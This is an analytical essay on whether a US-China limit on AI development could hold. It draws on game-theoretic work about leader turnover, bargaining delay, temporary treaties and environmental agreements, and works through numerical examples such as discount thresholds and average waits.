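A departing leader needs to care only mildly about the future to keep to a limit if the rival would respond quickly, because a quick response reduces the gain from a final breach. If the successor is unreliable, the leader needs to care twice as much, because the limit is less worth protecting when it may not survive the handover.

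### Two leaders with different horizons

In early December 2026, Trump has a little over two years left, or about two periods with a one-year response lag. If he cared only about his time in office and Beijing knew it, both governments would expect him to race in the last period, so neither would have a reason to keep the limit in the period before. If h were 25% or more and his successor were dependable, the limit would hold to the end of his term and beyond.

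Xi Jinping has no fixed date for leaving office. China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and the more powerful post of Communist Party general secretary never had one. If his chance of remaining in charge is 95% a year, his personal discount factor is 0.76 when the country's is 0.8, still well above 1/2. But Xi is 73, and even if he stays in power, an AI limit will not last if he expects the American president to abandon it.

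Many observers expect Xi to seek a fourth term as general secretary at the 2027 party congress. A quiet relationship with Washington helps him before then, but an AI limit that appeared to freeze an American lead might not, if rivals in the party could present it as weakness. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders concede more when the outcome of a dispute has less effect on their tenure and when losing office is less dangerous. They also argue that the tenure of democratic leaders depends relatively little on how a war turns out. A Chinese leader who fell from power could lose much more than a retired American president, so Xi may have to be more careful about which agreements he signs, even if he can be more patient about keeping them.

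### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Short tenure can also strengthen a limit on AI if the victim of a breach punishes the leader who ordered it. In McGillivray and Smith's model (*Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, 2000), the injured country refuses to cooperate while the offending leader holds office, but is willing to cooperate with the successor. Citizens can end the punishment by replacing their leader, so a leader who wants to stay in office has a reason not to cheat.

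Suppose holding office is worth V points per period to a leader, on top of what the country gets. Cheating brings T once and then dismissal, after which the country returns to mutual restraint under someone else. The leader keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + V).

In McGillivray and Smith's example, with T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the threshold under grim trigger is 1/2. Under a leader-specific threat it falls to 1/11 if V, the value leaders place on their jobs, is 10. With the payoffs used here, the same V lowers it from 1/2 to 1/6. The leader-specific threat has a lower threshold than grim trigger whenever V is larger than R − P, the difference in payoff between mutual restraint and mutual racing.

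Citizens will dismiss a leader who cheats only if the loss from replacing him is no more than (R − P)δ / (1 − δ), which is 8 points when δ is 0.8. McGillivray and Smith note that if citizens lose less by replacing the leader than the 2 points they gain from a breach, they do best when he cheats and they then dismiss him. The leader refuses to cheat because citizens would punish him even if they wanted the breach.

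Jordan is one of their examples. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because it would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in February 1999, they quickly offered support to his son, although Jordan's policy had hardly changed.

The model gives less reason to expect an AI limit between the United States and China to hold, because its benefits depend on both leaders being easy to remove. If either leader is secure, the threshold returns to the ordinary 1/2, even if the other country's voters would readily punish a breach. Party elders led by Deng Xiaoping forced out two Chinese general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, but nobody in Beijing today has comparable authority over Xi.

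Term limits are a further problem on the American side. McGillivray and Smith assume that citizens can dismiss or keep a leader after every period. They add that holding elections only every few periods would change little, but a second-term president faces no further election. In his final period he will lose the job whether he cheats or not, so V drops out of his calculation and only his party and his concern for what comes afterwards restrain him.

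### What changes when leaders change

The United States and China are a mixed pair, one democracy and one autocracy, and past studies suggest that mixed pairs cooperate less. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Leeds modelled leaders who differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can bear a failed policy and how easily they can adjust to new conditions. She predicted that two democracies or two autocracies would cooperate more readily than a mixed pair, and found support in the Conflict and Peace Data Bank, a record of events between states. In *Beneath the Surface* (1999), Leeds and Davis found that non-democracies tended to act with more conflict and less cooperation toward democracies between 1953 and 1978. According to Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff in *Free to Trade* (2000), pairs of democracies also had more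 open trade relations than mixed pairs between 1960 and 1990.

Most of this evidence comes from the Cold War, when democracies and communist states were on opposite sides, so part of the gap may be due to that conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union were also a mixed pair, yet they signed the arms agreements of 1963 and 1972.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied how bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 fared when a change of leader brought a different set of social groups to power. Such changes were associated with governments breaking off alliances before their scheduled end in non-democracies, but had no effect on the chance of an early end in democracies. This is evidence against the usual complaint that a new democratic government may break its predecessor's promises.

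*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the test to UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Its data covered countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. Democracies were at least as consistent as non-democracies, and Mattes gives two reasons in her interview. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, so successive leaders tend to share some supporters. Legislatures, courts and officials can also block or slow a change that a leader wants. During Trump's first term, Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia, and the United States stayed in NATO despite his complaints.

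The exception was trade, where democracies also changed course when a new leader had different supporters. Mattes points out that trade has clear winners and losers at home. A cap on AI development would also have winners and losers, including chip makers, AI companies and the states that host data centres, so it may be more exposed to elections than an alliance is.

Other results are mixed. McGillivray and Smith (2004) found that trade between states fell after a change of leader in autocracies but stayed fairly stable in democracies. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a new autocratic leader greatly raised the risk of a World Trade Organization dispute, while a new democratic leader did not. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, expected a new leader to reduce a country's arms orders from its previous suppliers, but found no such effect between 1950 and 2022, even in highly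 personalised autocracies. Arms sales may survive a change of leader because suppliers want to keep their influence.

The findings about democracies may not describe the United States in 2029. Mattes warns that in a polarised country centrist voters no longer pull leaders towards moderate policies, and that some leaders may want to undo what the other side has done. A president who expects his successor to undo a limit has less reason to protect it in his final year, as the last column of the table shows.

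### New leaders and coming elections

A change of leader also removes what each government has learned about the other. In *The Turnover Trap* (2007), Scott Wolford argued that new leaders want to build a reputation for resolve, and that their opponents want to find out how resolved they are. Both motives raise the risk of conflict early in a term. If a limit on AI were in force in January 2029, the new president might take a hard line over a minor violation, or Beijing might commit one to see how the president responded, so grim trigger would be a dangerous strategy in those months.

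The approach of an election seems to have the opposite effect, at least on war. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in *Election Cycles and War* (1991) that democracies entered more wars early in the electoral cycle than near its end. Withdrawals from the American-led coalition in Iraq followed a similar pattern. According to *Paths towards coalition defection*, a change of leader led to an early exit only when the new leader was on the left and no election was near. In many other cases, the leaders who had sent the troops withdrew them, and they faced no election when they announced the withdrawal.

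This suggests that a limit is safer in an election year than in the year after. But the pattern does not always hold. In May 2020, less than six months before a presidential election, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

### Agreements that ended and agreements that lasted

The record of American arms agreements gives a rough idea of how much a change of president matters. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

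| Agreement | US participation | Changes of party in the White House that it survived | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | 3 | George W. Bush withdrew |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | 3 | Trump withdrew |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–18 | 0 | Trump withdrew |
| New START | 2011–26 | 3 | It expired |

In these four cases, the White House changed party 12 times, and the United States withdrew after three of those changes. If a successor had a one-in-four chance of abandoning a limit, the h required in the table of weights above would rise from 25% to 33% with a one-year lag. The true risk for an average agreement is probably lower, because three of these four are well known partly for how they ended.

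Each withdrawal also had other causes. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Bush wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. The Obama administration had accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, five years before Trump left it, so his decision was partly punishment, which cooperation in a repeated game depends on. Russia denied the violation. Having a long-serving leader did not make Russia a more reliable partner. Vladimir Putin had led the country, as president or prime minister, for nearly 15 years at the time of the accusation, and he later suspended Russia's participation in New START.

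The Iran deal comes closest to a breach caused by a change of leader alone. Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran waited about a year and then began to exceed them. When Joe Biden tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, and Biden could not give one.

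Senate approval does not stop a later president from leaving a treaty. Bush left the ABM treaty and Trump left the INF treaty without asking for the Senate's consent, although it had approved both. When Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case. Approval may still help, because a treaty needs support from both parties to win two-thirds of the Senate.

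New START nearly expired just after a change of US president. Trump's first administration did not agree an extension with Moscow. Biden did so in February 2021, two weeks after taking office and two days before the treaty would have expired. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, so by 2026 a new president could not have extended it again under its terms.

Other agreements have outlasted many leaders. The Limited Test Ban Treaty has been in force since 1963, under every US president since Kennedy. The United States and China have kept up a science and technology agreement since Carter and Deng signed it in 1979. They renewed it in December 2024 only after narrowing it to basic research and excluding critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

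Nuclear testing offers a closer parallel to an AI limit. The United States and China signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996 and neither ratified it, but neither carried out a declared nuclear explosion between then and the end of 2025. That restraint lasted through five American presidents and three Chinese leaders without a binding treaty. Trump put it in doubt in October 2025, when he said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions. Testing differs from AI in that sensors around the world can detect all but very small explosions, and a single test would not give either side a decisive advantage.

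### Does China plan for the long run?

In 1972 Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, reportedly told Richard Nixon that it was too early to judge the French Revolution. Chas Freeman, who interpreted for Nixon on that trip, said in 2011 that Zhou had meant the 1968 student protests in Paris, but people who think China is more patient than its democratic rivals often cite the remark.

China has published five-year plans since the 1950s, and the Communist Party has set goals for 2035 and 2049. The party has governed throughout, so no election brings in a government whose supporters want to reverse its policies. But some of those policies have changed abruptly. Beijing dropped its strict COVID-19 controls within weeks in late 2022, after defending them for almost three years. Democracies can also keep a policy for decades, as the United States did with the containment of the Soviet Union under nine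 presidents, from Truman to George H. W. Bush.

A government that plans far ahead may also fail to keep a long-term promise. China has a plan for 2049, and in the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration it promised that Hong Kong's way of life would remain unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2017, its foreign ministry called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The British government called the law a clear breach of the declaration, but Beijing denies this. Hong Kong was a poor test of reciprocity, since Britain had little left to withhold.

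Even patient leaders would break a limit on AI if doing so were likely enough to win a lasting advantage, and impatient leaders are sometimes more willing to cooperate. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), David Edelstein argued that established powers often cooperate with a rising rival because their leaders want the benefits now and leave an uncertain danger for later. A rising power with a long horizon also has reason to cooperate, since it would rather postpone a confrontation until it is stronger. His argument fits trade, where the gains come first, but a limit on AI requires each side to give up an advantage now for a safer future. An American president with a short horizon might therefore sell chips to China, which earns money at once, and still refuse a cap on compute.

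### "As long as you and I are in charge"

At the start of their talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". He was describing the whole relationship, not a limit on AI, and leaders often flatter each other at summits. Taken literally, though, the remark makes good relations depend on two people, one of whom has two years left in the White House, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In McGillivray and Smith's model, a change of leader lets states start afresh after a quarrel, whereas Trump's remark implies that a change of leader could end their cooperation.

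Some Chinese observers played down the role of domestic politics. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Republican setbacks in the midterm elections had not altered Trump's basic approach to China (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was less hopeful. In a Bloomberg report published by the Straits Times, he called the meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change the American decision to compete.

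Trump's goodwill has limits even while he is in office. His own Commerce Department issued the new chip rule three days before the meeting. Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, two of the officials who sat beside him there, run departments that helped draft the latest curbs. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, the month the trade truce is due to expire, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips.

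Personal warmth between leaders may also be a weak basis for lasting restraint. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that a leader with new preferences may be more conciliatory, but that only a change in a country's governing institutions should end a rivalry. Neither the United States nor China is about to change its institutions for the other's benefit. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" and thinks Beijing should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of his team before the G20 summit in Miami. That advice makes sense if Beijing expects the next administration to be harder to deal with.

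## How a long horizon can delay agreement

Beijing has a reason to settle quickly with Trump if it expects the next American administration to be harder to deal with. Two governments that expect an agreement to last for decades have less reason to hurry, because they will have to live with its terms. Patience makes a limit easier to keep as long as breaking it cannot bring a lasting advantage, but it can also stop rivals from agreeing to one in the first place.

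### Bargaining first, enforcement second

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, criticised how Axelrod, Keohane and others had applied the repeated prisoner's dilemma to world politics. That game has only one way to cooperate, but real negotiators have many possible treaties to choose from and disagree about which is best, so they must settle on one before they can enforce anything.

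Fearon therefore combined two games. First, two states bargain over which of two treaties to adopt, and each prefers a different one. Then they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen treaty sets the payoffs from cooperation, and each responds to a breach by never cooperating again (grim trigger).

In the second game, as usual, a long horizon and quick detection make a treaty easier to keep. Lopsided treaties are harder to keep because the state with the worse terms gains more by cheating and has less to lose. With the payoffs used here, a state that gets 2.5 instead of 3 from a limit has a critical discount factor of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

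How the states bargain depends on which treaties they expect to be enforceable. If neither treaty would hold, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, and may talk for show or sign something vague. If only one would hold, the state that dislikes it gives in at once, since holding out cannot win it anything better. The states bargain hard only when the horizon is long enough for both treaties to hold.

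### The waiting game

Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each state waits for the other to give in. Until one does, both go without the benefits of cooperation.

Suppose one version of an AI limit gives Washington 3.5 points a year and Beijing 2.5, and another version reverses the figures. Racing gives each state 1 point a year, and both discount the future at 10% a year. A state that holds out for its preferred version gives up 1.5 points a year, the difference between the worse version and racing. It hopes to win an extra point a year for ever, which is worth 10 points today.

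In the equilibrium with the longest wait, each state is indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. This requires each to expect the other to give in at a rate of 15% a year, because 15% of the 10-point prize equals the 1.5 points lost by waiting a year. Their combined rate is 30% a year, so the deadlock lasts 3.3 years on average. If the discount rate is 5%, the prize is worth 20 points, each state gives in at half the rate, and the average wait doubles.

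The table applies Fearon's formula to other cases. The gap is the difference between the better and worse terms, which always average 3 points.

| Gap in points a year | Average wait at a 5% discount rate | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 0.5 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 1 | 6.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 20 years | 10 years | 4 years |

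With a one-year response lag, both versions of the limit would hold in every cell, so enforcement problems do not explain why the states fail to agree. Under the earlier conversion from timelines to discount rates, the three columns correspond to governments that expect transformative AI in roughly 35, 10 and three years. Shorter timelines make a limit harder to sustain, but they also lead states to settle its terms sooner.

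In Fearon's own example, the better treaty is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. They reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. In other equilibria, one side may give in at the start, so the model allows shorter average waits than these figures imply, but not longer ones.

Each state is indifferent between waiting and giving in, so on average neither gets more than if it had accepted the worse terms on the first day. With a gap of 1 point, delay uses up a quarter of the discounted value of cooperation, however patient the two sides are. A longer horizon therefore lengthens the wait, but the states lose the same share of that value. The longer wait still matters if AI keeps advancing in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can fail if capabilities are already far ahead of safety when the two sides try to begin.

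### How far the model can be trusted

The most restrictive assumption in Fearon's model is that only two treaties are possible. States can usually compromise, and Fearon concedes that when both sides know each other's position and can make any offer, they typically agree at once. Delay can return when each is unsure what the other would accept, because a state can hold out to show that it has less need for a deal. Negotiators can adjust a cap on compute in small steps, but a pause on a class of systems leaves less room for compromise, so it may be more prone to deadlock.

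Fearon cites the Cold War as evidence. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that Washington should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. Fearon thinks Dulles saw the race as costly but expected Moscow to give in first. When satellites later made it possible to check missile numbers, the main obstacle to the 1972 limits was disagreement over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

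Fearon also notes that border disputes and civil wars, whose settlements should last for decades, often drag on, while central banks quickly agree to support a currency for a few months. But these cases differ in many other ways, and he offers no systematic test because leaders' discount rates are hard to measure.

### An experiment on patience and shifting power

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley set the discount rate directly in a laboratory game based on Fearon's earlier model of preventive war, in which one side expects to grow weaker. This game tests a different mechanism from the waiting game, but here too a longer horizon should make a peaceful bargain harder to reach.

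In each round, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1 point. If B refused, each paid 0.2 points, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% in the first round to 70% from the second onward, so B had reason to refuse early. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.3 in some sessions and 0.7 in others. In theory, B should accept an opening offer of 0.73 when the continuation probability is 0.3. When it is 0.7, B should refuse even the whole first-round prize, because A will offer so little later.

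Each version had 36 students, who played one game against each of 11 opponents and then repeated the series. In the first series, B refused just over half of opening offers in both versions. In the second series, when players had more experience, B refused 51% with the shorter horizon and 63% with the longer one (p = 0.08, so chance could explain the gap). Among offers of 0.7 or more, the refusal rates were 35% and 61%, a much clearer difference.

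The theory was right about the direction of the effect but not its size. Players with the shorter horizon refused about a third of the generous offers, and those with the longer horizon accepted many they should have refused. A refusal also ended the bargaining, whereas two governments that fail to agree on an AI limit can try again the next month. The experiment therefore supports the broader claim that patience can hurt cooperation, but provides little evidence about how long a deadlock would last.

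### What Washington and Beijing would hold out for

Any limit on AI has to start from unequal positions. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers can use 100 units of computing power to train a model and Chinese developers 40. A freeze at current levels would preserve that ratio for as long as the treaty lasted, so Washington would want one soon, while its lead is large. Beijing would prefer to wait, or to have a common ceiling, so that it could catch up. A ceiling of 40 would remove the American hardware advantage at once, but a ceiling of 200 would let Washington keep using its larger chip supply for years, so Washington would want any ceiling to be high.

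Chip controls belong to the same dispute because they affect how quickly China's 40 can grow. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

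Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But separate meetings would make it harder to trade concessions, and relaxed chip controls are one of the few things Washington could offer Beijing in return for a freeze that preserves the American lead.

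The two sides also want different things from "guardrails". TAG24 reports that in May 2026, Scott Bessent described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's foreign ministry spoke of promoting AI's "development and governance". American proposals would put independent evaluators inside laboratories during training. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and that they give outside evaluators no such role. Each government would find it easier to adopt a standard close to its own practice.

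These disagreements do not show that the two governments are already in a war of attrition. Neither has proposed a figure for a cap. Even for the incident channel, public statements in mid-November did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Fearon's theory, states that expect to enforce an agreement fight over its details, so vague talks are a sign that they do not expect to enforce one. The vagueness could also mean that one government prefers racing to any limit the other would accept, as Evangelista thought American officials did in the 1950s.

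### Treaties with an end date

One remedy is to make the first treaty temporary. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. They resolved the dispute by limiting the agreement's duration and planning to renegotiate. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

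Treaties often have end dates. In the random sample that Koremenos analyses in *The Continent of International Law*, over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have one. She also found that states use end dates more often when they are unsure how the benefits of an agreement will change, as they would be with an agreement on AI.

In the waiting game, a shorter treaty reduces what a government gains by holding out. Suppose the AI limit with a gap of 1 point lasts five years, and both governments expect to renew it on time, on terms that favour neither side on average. At a 10% discount rate, the average wait falls from 3.3 years to 1.1.

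The drawback of a short treaty comes at the end of its term. A state with the worse terms can gain 2.5 points by racing in the final year, and it loses little if the treaty is about to lapse anyway. With a one-year response lag, it keeps the limit only if it sees at least a 13% chance that good behaviour will bring a lasting renewal on even terms. At a discount rate of 25%, it needs to see at least a 36% chance. If nobody expects a renewal, the expiry date becomes a known last round and the limit fails from the start. A short treaty also changes how much each side invests, which "What models of environmental treaties show" covers.

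Rival states can also disagree about how long a treaty should last. A state that expects to grow stronger puts itself at a disadvantage if it accepts terms that make leaving difficult, according to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*. Beijing, if it expects to catch up, would want a short treaty that is easy to leave. Washington would want a long one that is hard to leave, since it could expect worse terms at every renewal. Brazil accepted the risk of worse terms in coffee agreements, but a smaller share of the coffee market did not threaten its security.

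Renegotiation also works best when both sides can learn from the first treaty. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos shows that it is less useful when outside events make the treaty's effects hard to identify. If AI progress slowed under a five-year cap, the governments might not know whether the cap had caused the slowdown or researchers had run out of ideas.

### Whether fear of disaster speeds agreement

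Holding out does governments more harm if racing in the meantime is dangerous, so that each expects to lose another c points a year while both race. With a gap of 1 point, a permanent limit and a 10% discount rate, the average wait falls from 3.3 years to 2 when c is 1 and to 1.1 when c is 3.

Recent events give the objection some support. The Trump administration had shown little interest in continuing Biden's AI dialogue with China. That changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic judged its new model, Mythos, too dangerous for general release because of its skill at cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times attributes the revival of talks to alarm in Washington and Beijing about the model. But six months after the May summit, the two governments still had not agreed to any limit on AI development, so fear seems to have led them to talk but not to settle any terms.

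Fear also helps less when one side is more afraid than the other. In another version of Fearon's model, each state knows only how much it loses without a deal, between 1 and 2 points a year, and the better treaty is worth 1 point a year more than the worse one. At a 10% discount rate, a state that loses 1.9 points a year gives in after about six months, one that loses 1.5 after four years, and one that loses 1.1 after 17 years. The more frightened government therefore gets the worse terms, which gives both a reason to play down the danger. An American official who publicly called AI an urgent threat could give Beijing a reason to hold out for better terms.

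A government that thinks the serious danger will come from future systems can also hold out until those systems are close. By then, negotiators may have little time to agree on how to verify a limit.

The two governments could make the wait safer by pausing while they negotiate, as the nuclear powers paused testing from 1958 to 1961. But a pause would remove much of the pressure to agree, and the test moratorium collapsed before the powers had agreed on a permanent ban.

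## What models of environmental treaties show

Governments have made many treaties on pollution, although no authority can enforce those either. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while every country shares the benefit, so each would prefer that the others make the cuts. Countries can also stay out of a treaty or leave it. In 2011 Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, long after it became clear that it would miss its target. Economists have therefore asked which treaties countries would join and obey out of self-interest alone.

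### Why treaties with many members tend to achieve little

Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many members only when it improves little on what they would have done without it. Barrett (1998) uses a simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that makes the reasoning easier to follow.

In one of his examples, each country that cuts its pollution loses 4 points but brings 3 points to every country, including itself. A country that cuts alone has a net loss of 1 point, so none does. If all five countries cut, each gets 15 − 4 = 11. Now suppose that countries can choose to join a treaty, and that members always keep their promises. Two members get 2 points each, which is better than the zero they get without a treaty. A third country would get 5 points by joining and 6 by staying out, so the treaty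 stops at two members. The five countries together then get 22 points, compared with 55 if all of them cut.

In another example, a treaty can keep 150 countries as members. Each country's cut gives every country 1 point and costs the country making it 149. If one member left, the other 149 would gain nothing by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver would lose the benefit of their cuts. But with all 150 taking part, each country comes out only 1 point ahead.

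*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows the same result when countries can choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. In the standard version of that model, no treaty holds more than three members. In suitable units, a member of a four-country treaty gets 4.5 points by staying and 6 by leaving. Harstad notes that real treaties are often much larger, and that nearly every country has joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets countries choose their own pledges. He finds that modest commitments can attract more members.

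### Punishers who would rather forgive

These results assume that members keep their word. Barrett also studied a repeated game without that assumption, in which the threat of punishment has to deter members from breaking the agreement. He required the punishment to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that have to carry it out would not all prefer to cancel it. Otherwise diplomats could meet after a breach and agree to start again, and the threat would not work as a deterrent. The earlier calculations for grim trigger left out this requirement.

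Grim trigger fails this test. If Beijing broke a limit on AI and both sides then raced forever, each would get 1 point per period. Each would get 3 if they restored the limit, so a government that foresaw this would not take the threat of endless racing seriously.

Barrett's alternative is a strategy called "getting even". The cheater has to cooperate while the others defect, for as many periods as it cheated, and then everyone cooperates again. In a game with three countries, each cut gives every country 3 points and takes 4 from the country that makes it. While the cheater is being punished, the other two get 3 points each from its cut. If they forgave it at once, all three would cut and get 5 points each, so the two would rather forgive, and the threat of punishment is not credible. With only two countries, the punisher gets 3 points by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so it punishes.

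Two-player games always pass this test in Barrett's model, which is encouraging for a limit between two powers. With the payoffs used here, a government that races while the cheater makes amends gets 5 instead of 3, so it would lose by forgiving early. The credible threat requires more patience than grim trigger, with a discount factor of at least 2/3 (the same as tit-for-tat) rather than 1/2.

The cheater also has to accept its punishment, and with AI that could be dangerous. Suppose δ is 0.8 and, as in the earlier example, a government that holds back while its rival races might lose for good and get −9 points per period. It would hold back for one period to restore the limit if the chance of losing were 10%, but at about 15% or more it would rather race for ever. A milder penalty, such as giving up chips or accepting a tariff, might then be the most that a government caught cheating would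 agree to.

### Trade measures

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known success among environmental treaties. Barrett argues that its payoffs were unusually favourable because the benefits of a ban were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had followed. The treaty also had to attract poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside it.

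The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying out partly by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. The threat was believable because imports from non-members would have undone the members' own efforts, which gave members a reason to enforce the restrictions. Staying out also became more costly as more countries joined.

The Kyoto Protocol had no trade restrictions. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) considers adding them to a climate treaty but warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. Almost every product takes energy to make, so restrictions broad enough to hurt a polluter would also hurt the countries that imposed them. He recommends separate but linked agreements, some of them on individual gases.

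Several proposals for AI rely on economic pressure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes responding to open violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites research finding that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms.

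A ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside an AI limit would be the closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, because it would also protect the limit. It might keep a third country from building frontier systems. It would do less to keep China in compliance, since the United States already withholds many advanced chips from China and cannot threaten to withhold those. If the United States relaxed its controls as part of an agreement, it could threaten to restore them, but China would have had time to stockpile chips.

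### How long a treaty lasts and what members invest

A treaty's length also affects how much its members invest in clean technology. Suppose a country has built many wind farms when a climate treaty comes up for renewal. Strict limits would now cost it little, so the other members can press it to accept a smaller allowance than countries that built none. Countries that expect this invest less, which economists call the hold-up problem. Harstad shows that a series of short treaties can leave everyone worse off than no treaty if investment falls far enough.

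In his model, the best length for a treaty balances this loss against the disadvantage of fixing limits before anyone knows what they should be. A longer term is better when technology lasts long or other countries can copy it, and a shorter term is better when the future is very uncertain.

The same problem could arise with a limit on AI. A government that had developed specialised systems that were useful within a cap would lose less from a stricter one, and its rival could use that to push for a stricter cap in the next negotiation. With talks due every two years, each government might put off developing such systems. A ten-year cap could reduce this incentive to delay, but AI changes so fast that the cap would probably be set at the wrong level long before it ended.

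Harstad suggests a way round this difficulty. The members can set deliberately strict limits that stay in force until they agree on new ones. Each country then invests so that it can live with the old limits if the talks fail, and the members loosen them when they meet. But his model assumes that countries obey the old limits in the meantime. The longer the talks went on, the more tempting it would become to break a strict cap on AI.

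The hold-up problem can also encourage countries to join a treaty. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, study countries that can agree on emissions but not on investment. If enough countries join, they sign a long treaty and invest heavily. If one stays out, the others sign a short treaty, hoping it will join the next one, and invest little until then. Their lower investment also hurts the country that stayed out, so it has less reason to stay out.

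With a discount factor of 0.9, the formulas give a maximum of 21 members when the cost of green technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy. If it rises twice as steeply, the maximum is four. This result has little bearing on a treaty between only Washington and Beijing, because if one leaves, no group remains to sign a short treaty without it.

### Technology that makes cheating less attractive

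In *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) drop the assumption that countries obey the limits they have agreed to. In each period of their model, countries invest in technology, then choose high or low emissions, and everyone can see both choices. If any country breaks the agreement, all of them permanently return to polluting.

If the countries are patient enough, this threat works without any special investment. If they are less patient, the best agreement they can sustain requires them to invest more in clean energy than would otherwise make sense, because a country with plenty of wind power gains little from burning extra coal. It also requires them to invest less in technology that makes pollution more profitable, such as oil drilling. More controversially, they should spend less on adapting to a warmer climate, because a country that has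 protected itself loses less if the agreement collapses.

Such spending can be worthwhile under the payoffs used here. Suppose each government spends 0.2 points per period on specialised systems, which meet so many of its needs that racing alone is worth 4 instead of 5. Keeping the limit is now worth 2.8 per period, while a breach brings 3.8 once and then 1 in every later period. The critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.36. A government with a discount factor of 0.4 could now keep the limit, but one at 0.6 would have kept it anyway, so its spending would be wasted.

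A stock of unrestricted chips is the closest AI equivalent of oil-drilling equipment. It makes breaking an agreement more profitable and, as Aarne and Petrie fear, faster.

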